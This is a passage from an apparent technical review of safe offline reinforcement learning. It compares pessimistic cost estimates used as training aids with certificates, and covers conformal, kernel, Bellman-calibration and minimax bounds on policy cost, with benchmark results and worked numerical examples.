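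When the logging policy was within the limit, staying close to the logs helped the simpler version, but the full version met the limit more strictly. When the logging policy was over the limit, staying close to it was a disadvantage. All the baselines far exceeded the limit, and only the version with the upper bound generally met it, though its reward was lower with very small datasets.

The researchers also tested four simulated control tasks, including a walker and a humanoid, with five runs per setting. In the main test, 80% of the logged episodes met the constraint. The simpler version still often exceeded the limit, and the upper bound made violations less common. Larger values of ε gave more cautious policies.

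These results show that the bound improves the policies, but they don't show how often it holds. The random-problem results are average costs over all runs. If half of the policies cost 0.05 and half cost 0.14, the average would be 0.095, which is within the limit even though half of the policies exceed it. The paper describes the method as having "the goal of yielding a cost-conservative policy" and doesn't present the bound as a certificate.

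### Results on the DSRL benchmark

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSRL, a standard test with 38 tasks in two robot simulators and a driving simulator. Researchers train a policy on the logs, run it in the simulator, and divide its average cost by the cost limit, so a score above 1 is a violation. The table shows COptiDICE's scores from that paper and two others, *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). The three studies used different limits and selections of tasks.

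| Study | Safety-Gymnasium average | Bullet-Safety-Gym average | MetaDrive average | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1.54 | 2.86 | 2.22 | 7 of 23 |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.78 | 1.47 | 1.58 | 13 of 38 |
| Keswani and colleagues, tighter limits | 6.96 | 7.64 | 10.26 | 2 of 26 |

In the first study, imitating only the logged episodes that met the constraint kept the score within the limit on 19 of the 23 tasks, although it usually earned less reward than the best methods. Liu and colleagues say the key challenge for methods based on Q-functions is estimating cost accurately. If the cost is underestimated, the penalty during training is too small and the policy becomes too risky.

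Kim and colleagues found a related problem in newer distribution-correction methods. These methods omit part of the gradient to make training more stable, and as a result their weights measure how much more often the new policy chooses an action in a given state, but not how much more often it reaches that state. In the earlier robot example, the hazardous zone made up 3% of the logs, its true density ratio was 3, and the policy cost was 0.9. If the new policy acted like the logging policy inside the zone, these weights would be 1 there, and the estimated cost would be 0.3.

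Their method, CORSDICE, adds a second optimisation to recover the missing state ratio. In tests on rewards, this cut the estimate's typical error from 90.6 to 20.7 for a hopping robot and from 111.6 to 9.2 for a walking one. CORSDICE scored below 1, meaning within the cost limit, on all 38 DSRL tasks, even though it compares a plain cost estimate with the limit and adds no margin. Correcting the estimate was apparently enough to produce policies within the limit, but it would not be enough to certify each policy, because ten of the scores were between 0.9 and 1 and each was an average over only 100 episodes.

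An average across training runs can also hide a failure in one of them. Under the tighter limits, Keswani and colleagues found that only their own method, FOCAL, and the earlier FISOR had average costs within the limit on all 26 tasks. On one navigation task, FOCAL's three training runs had an average cost of 0.65 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.10. Since costs can't be negative, one of the three policies must have cost nearly twice the limit. Similarly, *DexDICE* (2026) reports average costs below the limit in all three groups of tasks on a revised version of the benchmark, but its method exceeded the limit on seven of the 38 tasks.

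### Training aid or certificate?

A pessimistic cost estimate can serve as a training aid, which should lead the optimiser to safe policies, or as a certificate, which should be at or above the true cost with a stated probability. A method can succeed in one role and fail in the other. If its bound is too low in most runs, it fails as a certificate but is still a good training aid as long as the resulting policies stay within budget. Conversely, a bound that always holds is useless to the optimiser if it is always too high for any policy to be approved.

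The case for using pessimism as a training aid is that it seems to need little accuracy. FOCAL uses the higher of two learned hazard estimates, which has no stated coverage, yet it stayed within the limit on average in every task. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) reports that violations rose only slightly when its cost estimator stopped training after as little as 20% of the usual steps. Requiring valid coverage at every training step would make the optimiser far more conservative and could keep it from finding policies that are both safe and useful.

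But researchers know these policies are safe because they ran them in a simulator. Someone with only logs can't do that, and a good record on 38 simulated tasks doesn't give the probability that a particular policy on a new task is within budget. A certificate computed on held-out data can give a guarantee for the whole procedure, however the optimiser found the policy. The diabetes experiment shows why this matters, because the ordinary algorithm often made low blood sugar more common even though its objective penalised it.

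An evaluator can combine pessimistic training with a test on separate data, as Thomas and colleagues do when they search for a candidate that is likely to pass and then test it on held-out data. Suppose the budget is 25 and the held-out standard error is 2.24. If ordinary training produces a policy with a true cost of 23, that policy has a 23% chance of passing a 95% test. If pessimistic training produces one with a true cost of 18, it has a 93% chance, whether or not the bound used in training was valid.

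## Can a bound that falls short be recalibrated or replaced?

When an upper bound on cost fails too often, the evaluator can widen its margin or switch to another kind of bound. Conformal calibration measures a prediction's error on held-out data and widens the prediction by that amount. Unlike the reward noise and debiasing described earlier, it leaves the underlying estimator unchanged. Some other bounds guarantee their coverage at every sample size, but they are usually much wider.

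### Widening a prediction by its past errors

Suppose first that the target policy collected the logs. The evaluator gets a 95% upper bound on the cost of a new episode as follows.

1. Split the logged episodes into a training set and a calibration set.
2. On the training set, fit any model that predicts an episode's total cost from its starting state.
3. For each of the n calibration episodes, subtract the predicted cost from the actual cost.
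4. Sort these errors and take the one at position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up.
5. Add that error to the prediction for the new episode.

With 99 calibration episodes, step 4 picks the 95th-smallest error. If that error is 12 and the model predicts a cost of 10, the bound is 22. The new episode's error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 errors, so the probability that it exceeds the chosen error is at most 5%. This argument needs only exchangeability, as in the earlier calculation for an ensemble's highest prediction. The bound is therefore valid even when the model is bad, although it will be loose. With fewer than 19 calibration episodes, even adding the largest error doesn't guarantee 95% coverage, so the method gives no finite bound.

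The 95% coverage is an average over calibration sets. With 99 calibration episodes and no ties, about 44% of calibration sets give a margin that covers fewer than 95% of future episodes. Wan, Li and Wu (2025), in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, choose a larger error from the sorted list, so that the margin covers at least 95% of future outcomes in at least a chosen share of datasets, such as 95%. With 100 calibration errors, the margin is the 99th-smallest error instead of the 96th. This guarantee needs at least 59 calibration errors, whereas correcting the standard method with a general inequality would take about 600.

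### One episode's cost and the average cost

A conformal bound usually covers the cost of one future episode, but a budget limits the average cost across episodes. Suppose a policy's cost is zero in 97% of episodes and 1,000 in the other 3%. Its average cost is 30, which exceeds a budget of 25, even though zero is a valid 95% upper bound on the cost of one episode.

The bound can also be too strict. If episode costs are normal with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, the 95% bound for one episode is about 36. More data would bring a bound on the average down towards 20, but the bound for one episode would stay near 36.

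If episodes have a largest possible cost, C, the evaluator can convert one bound into the other. When at least 95% of episodes cost no more than q,

J_c ≤ 0.95q + 0.05C.

With q = 10 and C = 200, the policy cost is at most 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 200 = 19.5. This conversion needs a coverage guarantee for the dataset in hand, like that of Wan and colleagues. If the guarantee holds only on average over datasets, coverage could be well below 95% for this one.

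An evaluator would need estimation errors for whole policies to calibrate a bound on policy cost directly. If the true costs of 19 earlier policies were known, the largest underestimate among them would be a valid 95% margin for a twentieth policy from the same source. Few evaluators have such a record, and a policy that an optimiser picked for its low estimated cost isn't exchangeable with the others.

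### Reweighting the errors for a new policy

When another policy collected the logs, its errors may not resemble the target policy's. Weighted conformal prediction gives each calibration error a share of

wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w_new),

where w is a density ratio for the starting state and the outcome. The new episode's own share goes to an infinitely large error. If that share exceeds 5%, there is no finite 95% bound, or the bound is the largest possible cost if one is known.

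In the earlier risky-route example, 2% of logged episodes end in a violation, compared with 16% under the target policy. The density ratio is therefore 8 for an episode with a violation and 0.86 for one without. Suppose the log has 50 episodes, none with a violation, and the model predicts zero cost. Without weights, a new episode's share of the total is 1/51, or 2%. This is below 5%, so the bound is zero, although 16% of the target policy's episodes have a violation. With the true weights, a new episode with a violation has a share of 8/(50 × 0.86 + 8), or 16%. This is above 5%, so the bound is correctly 1.

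But the evaluator has to know that the ratio is 8, and a log without violations contains no direct evidence of that. Any estimate below about 2.3 would bring the bound back to zero.

Estimating the ratios can lower the guaranteed coverage by half the average absolute error in the weights. If the evaluator estimated the violation's ratio as 4 and rescaled the other ratio to keep the average at 1, a 95% guarantee would fall by 8 percentage points to 87%.

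Mandyam and colleagues tested how errors in the logging policy's probabilities affect actual coverage in an inventory problem with 11 equally likely actions. They shifted ten of the probabilities from 9.1% to either 10.1% or 8.1%. Coverage, which was meant to be 95%, fell from 98% to 84% for one method and from 96% to 90% for another. Such small errors matter because the importance weights multiply over the steps of an episode.

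Wan and colleagues avoid weighted quantiles by discarding data. They keep each logged record with probability w/B, where w is the ratio of the action's probability under the target policy to its probability under the logging policy, and B is the largest such ratio. If they know the logging policy, the kept records are a sample from the target policy. On the risky-route problem, treated as a single decision, they would keep every risky trip and one in 36 of the others, or an eighth of the log on average. They would therefore need about 470 logged records to get 59 for calibration, plus more to train the model. If 50 logged trips included no risky ones, only one or two would remain, and the method would give no finite bound. Their proof covers one-step problems with a finite B, which excludes any action that the logging policy never takes.

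### Combining real and synthetic episodes

*PERRY*, by Mandyam and colleagues, introduces two methods that combine logged episodes with synthetic ones from a generative model. The first, CP-Gen, uses conformal prediction to build an interval intended to cover the target policy's value from one starting state. It pairs each logged episode with synthetic ones that begin in the same state and follow the logging policy, and treats the differences between real and synthetic returns as calibration errors. It then reweights these errors towards the target policy and adds their central 95% range to the average synthetic return under that policy.

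The weight for a pair multiplies the action-probability ratios of both the real and the synthetic episode. Exact matches are rare in continuous problems, so CP-Gen averages these products over pairs with similar starting states and similar differences in return. The proof requires smooth policies, dynamics and weights. The averaging reduces coverage somewhat. With a four-dimensional state and the best choice of neighbourhood, the theorem's upper bound on that loss shrinks only as n^(−1/17), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the bound would take about 131,000 times as much data.

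The theorem covers the difference in return between one real and one synthetic episode, although Mandyam and colleagues present the result as an interval for the expected value. The interval can miss the expected value when high costs are rare. If 2% of real episodes cost 1,000 and every synthetic one costs zero, the central 95% of differences are all zero, so the interval contains only zero, while the expected cost is 20.

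The second method, DR-PPI, does target the policy's expected value over all starting states. Its estimate is

mean synthetic return + mean of [ weighted real return − mean synthetic return from the same start ],

where the synthetic episodes follow the target policy. DR-PPI splits the logs and swaps the halves, like the doubly robust interval described earlier. A normal interval around the estimate has the right coverage in large samples, even if the generative model is wrong. The proof assumes a known logging policy, good data support and bounded weights. In practice, Mandyam and colleagues cap the largest weights and sometimes skip the split when data are scarce. Their theory doesn't account for the bias from capping.

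The table shows coverage and average width for 95% intervals. There were 25 repetitions for HalfCheetah and 50 for each of the other tests.

| Test | CP-Gen: coverage | Average width | DR-PPI: coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 98% | 5,577 | 96% | 1,951 |
| Sepsis simulator | 92% | 1.44 | 96% | 1.17 |
| HalfCheetah | 92% | 65 | 96% | 292 |
| Hospital records | 94% | 0.21 | 98% | 1.16 |

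With 50 repetitions, the standard error for a true coverage rate of 95% is about three percentage points, so none of these figures is clearly too low. The widths of the intervals are a bigger problem. In the inventory test, the policy's true value was −429, and the width of the DR-PPI interval was more than four times the magnitude of that value.

The synthetic episodes made little difference to the width of DR-PPI's interval in most tests. In one comparison per problem, the interval was 20–25% narrower than that from plain importance weighting in the sepsis simulator and about the same width or slightly wider elsewhere. Pooling synthetic and real episodes without a correction gave very narrow intervals that missed the true value in all four tests. Intervals from a bootstrapped Q-function, which Mandyam and colleagues compared with CP-Gen, missed it in three of the four.

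Rare costs can also undo the benefit of a good generative model in DR-PPI. Suppose the model correctly predicts violations in 16% of episodes, but none of the 50 logged episodes contains one. Their weighted cost is zero, so the correction subtracts the predicted 16% and the estimate falls to about zero. If every episode starts in the same state and the synthetic sample is large, the margin is also close to zero.

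Mandyam and colleagues suggest computing both the DR-PPI interval and the bootstrapped importance-weighting interval and using the narrower one. This is risky for an upper bound on a rare cost, because low estimates tend to come with narrow intervals.

### Calibrating endless episodes

Nobody can observe the total cost of an episode that never ends, so Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, approximate it by adding the observed discounted rewards for k steps to a random draw from a learned distribution of what comes afterwards. The calibration error is the distance between this total and the predicted value. To adapt the calibration to a new policy, they resample logged segments in proportion to a density ratio for the first state times k action-probability ratios. They repeat the resampling 50 times and combine the resulting intervals.

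The result covers the discounted return of one future episode. For a 90% interval, they prove that large-sample coverage is at least

90% − ½ · E|ŵ − w| − √( 2Lγᵏ · D ),

where L is the highest value of the return's probability density and D is the expected largest distance, over all states, between the true and learned return distributions. The proof also requires the logging policy to give every action a probability above some positive minimum.

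Increasing k reduces the effect of a bad return model but makes the weights harder to estimate. Suppose returns are normal with a standard deviation of 2, the learned distribution is off by 0.5, γ is 0.8 and the weights are exact. The guaranteed coverage is then 50% with k = 1 and 64% with k = 5.

Actual coverage was much better in tests on a two-state problem and one with continuous states, each repeated 50 times. Gan and colleagues report coverage close to 90% for k from 1 to 5. Quantiles from the return model alone covered the truth too rarely. The intervals widened as k increased.

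These tests used mild policy changes. In the two-state problem, the probability of switching states changed from 0.4 to 0.5 in one state and from 0.8 to 0.7 in the other, so no single-step ratio exceeded 1.5. In Mountain Car, where the method also came close to 90%, both policies mixed the same trained policy with random actions, in proportions of 30% and 20%. The results don't show what happens when the target policy often takes actions that the logging policy rarely took.

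### Rescaling ensemble disagreement

*UNIQ*, introduced in the section on penalties, also uses a conformal step, but only to put ensemble disagreement on a common scale. Upadhyay computes the absolute Bellman error of the ensemble's average prediction for each held-out transition and takes a high quantile of these errors, q̂, as the scale. The method then divides the ensemble's standard deviation in each state by q̂ and makes the value estimate more cautious where this ratio is large.

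If transitions are exchangeable, the error on a new logged transition is at most q̂ with the chosen probability. This guarantee doesn't bound the policy's value, or even the error in a particular state. Upadhyay describes q̂ as a scale factor "rather than a per-state conformal guarantee".

Dividing by q̂ doesn't correct an overconfident ensemble either. If the members' disagreement is ten times too small but their average prediction is unchanged, q̂ stays the same and the rescaled disagreement is still ten times too small, which makes the method less cautious. A conformal correction for overconfidence would divide each held-out error by the ensemble's spread at that point, take a quantile of these ratios and multiply the spread by that quantile. Even this would cover one-step errors on logged transitions rather than the error in policy cost.

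The rescaling seems useful as a training aid. Removing it lowered the average score on four robot datasets from 59.4 to 45.2, with one run per dataset and most of the drop on one hopping dataset. UNIQ averaged 85.2 across nine datasets, compared with 81.6 for the method it builds on. These scores measure reward, and Upadhyay doesn't report how often any value bound held.

### Bellman calibration

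Another approach corrects the estimate itself, which could reduce the bias that an interval fails to cover. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) groups states by their predicted value. A prediction is Bellman calibrated if, in each group, it equals the average immediate reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state under the target policy.

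The same method works for costs. Suppose a group of states has a predicted cost of 10, but the immediate cost plus the discounted prediction for the next state averages 12. The method replaces 10 with 12 for the whole group, recomputes the targets with the corrected predictions, and repeats. If the logging policy is known, the calibration error shrinks roughly as √(B/n), where B is the number of groups and n is the number of transitions. The proof does not require the Q-function class to contain the true Q-function or to satisfy policy completeness.

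Calibration can't separate states that have the same prediction. Suppose a straight road and an icy bend both have a predicted cost of 10, but their true costs are 5 and 15. If the two are equally common in the logs, the prediction may already be calibrated. It would still underestimate the cost of a target policy that starts at the icy bend more often. Van der Laan and Kallus make this limit explicit in their bound on the total error. The bound adds the calibration error to the error of the best possible correction based on the original prediction alone, then multiplies the sum by a factor that grows with 1/(1 − γ) and with poorer data support.

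In simulations with predictions on the wrong scale, calibration usually reduced the squared error, for example by 37% after a change in rewards. In a test on a hopping robot, with 11 target policies and 20 splits of the data, the best variant reduced calibration error by about 21% but the error in policy value by only about 2%.

*Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* applies the same idea to density ratios. Its correction can stretch or compress the fitted ratios but never reverses their order. On simulated robots, the correction reduced the average error in policy value across four ratio estimators from 2.99 to 0.710. In CartPole, the error fell from 0.176 to 0.110.

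The benefit of correction depended on data support. On the robots, correction reduced the error by about 75–80% where the effective sample size was at least a tenth of the log, but increased it by 17% where the sample was smaller. It also raised the error of the best of the four estimators, from 0.465 to 1.03 on the robots. Using that estimator uncorrected would have been better than correcting the others.

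Neither form of Bellman calibration gives an interval. A calibrated cost estimate can still be too low, so the evaluator has to add a margin by another method.

### The price of a finite-sample guarantee

The concentration bounds of Thomas and colleagues, from the opening section, apply to the policy's expected return, not to the return of a single episode. They require independent episodes, known action probabilities and a known range of returns.

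For values between 0 and b, a standard inequality of the kind they build on, called empirical Bernstein, gives a 95% margin of

√( 2v · log(40) / n ) + 7b · log(40) / ( 3(n − 1) ),

where v is the sample variance. The first term resembles a normal margin. The second covers the chance that rare, very large values are missing from the sample, and it remains even if the sample variance is zero.

The table applies this margin to the risky-route example, where the true violation rate is 16%. It uses costs converted into rewards, as in the opening section, so that the weighted values lie between 0 and 8. Each bound is for a log with the expected mean and variance.

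| Logged episodes | Normal bound | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27% | 41% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 19% | 22% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 17% | 18% | 19% |

If 50 logged episodes contain no risky trips, the second term alone exceeds 1, so the bound is 100%. That bound is useless for certification but correct, whereas the normal bound on the directly weighted costs would be zero.

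This protection loosens the bound only modestly here because the largest weight is 8. The loosening grows quickly with the number of steps, as in the opening section's 20-step task, where Hoeffding's bound was useless even with 100,000 episodes.

### Every Q-function that fits the logs

*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (Feng, Ren and colleagues, 2020) avoids these products of weights by building a set of Q-functions that contains the true one with high probability. The upper bound on cost is the highest average cost from the starting states that any Q-function in the set predicts.

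To decide which Q-functions belong in the set, they use the kernel Bellman loss. This averages

eᵢ · k(xᵢ, xⱼ) · eⱼ

over pairs of logged transitions, where eᵢ is the Bellman error of transition i and the kernel k measures the similarity of two state-action pairs. For the true Q-function, errors from independent transitions average zero, so their products do too. A wrong Q-function tends to make errors of the same sign at similar points, which makes the loss positive. The set contains every candidate whose loss is below a threshold from a concentration inequality.

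The discount factor magnifies any remaining uncertainty. If every step costs 1 and γ is 0.9, a constant prediction Q has a Bellman error of 1 − 0.1Q. Allowing errors of up to 0.2 in either direction keeps every prediction from 8 to 12 in the set, so the upper bound is 12 when the true cost is 10. With γ = 0.99, the same tolerance gives a bound of 120 when the true cost is 100.

The guarantee requires the true Q-function to belong to the candidate class. A richer class makes this more plausible but widens the interval. Feng and colleagues report tight intervals in several settings and also use the method to check and correct estimates from other methods. A 2021 follow-up from the same group extends the finite-sample guarantee to dependent transitions from unknown logging policies.

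### Measuring approximation error

Kernel intervals account for sampling error within an assumed class. In *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization* (2020), Jiang and Huang instead measure approximation error, or misspecification bias.

They start from the doubly robust formula, written as a function L(w, q) of a candidate density ratio w and a candidate Q-function q. As before, L equals the policy's value if either candidate is correct. This leads to two endpoints:

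A = min over w of [ max over q of L(w, q) ]

B = max over w of [ min over q of L(w, q) ]

If the class of Q-functions contains the truth, B is a lower bound on the policy's value and A is an upper bound. If instead the class of ratios contains the truth, and both classes are convex, A is the lower bound and B is the upper bound. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to know which class contains the truth. The distance between A and B measures how badly the other class is misspecified, and it is zero if both classes contain the truth.

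In the example where every step costs 1 and γ is 0.9, suppose the only available ratio is 0.8 instead of the correct 1. The formula becomes

L = q + 10 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.1q) = 8 + 0.2q.

If the Q-functions are the constants from 8 to 12, which include the true cost of 10, the interval runs from 9.6 to 10.4. With the correct ratio, both ends would be 10. If the Q-functions are only the constants from 7 to 9, both classes are wrong, and the interval runs from 9.4 to 9.8, which misses the true cost.

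This interval does not account for sampling noise, so it is narrow when the models nearly agree with the logged process, however few episodes there are. An evaluator with finite data has to add an allowance for that noise.

### Actions that the logs never contain

Held-out data come from the same logs as the training data, so they have the same gaps. A conformal method can measure errors only for observed outcomes, and Bellman calibration can compare predictions only with logged transitions. A kernel interval may become very wide for an untried action, but its width depends on the assumed class of Q-functions.

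No calculation on the logs can remove this limit. Suppose the target policy takes an untried action in 10% of episodes, and its other episodes cost 10 on average. The policy cost is 10 if episodes with the untried action also cost 10 on average, but 29 if they cost 200. The logs have the same distribution in both cases because the logging policy never takes that action.

With a budget of 25, any rule that uses only the logs approves the policy equally often in both environments. If it approves the policy 90% of the time in the first environment, where the policy is safe, it also approves it 90% of the time in the second, where the policy is over budget. Keeping wrong approvals below 5% would mean rejecting the policy more than 95% of the time even where it is safe. To do better, the evaluator needs either an assumption that rules out the second environment or data from trying the action.
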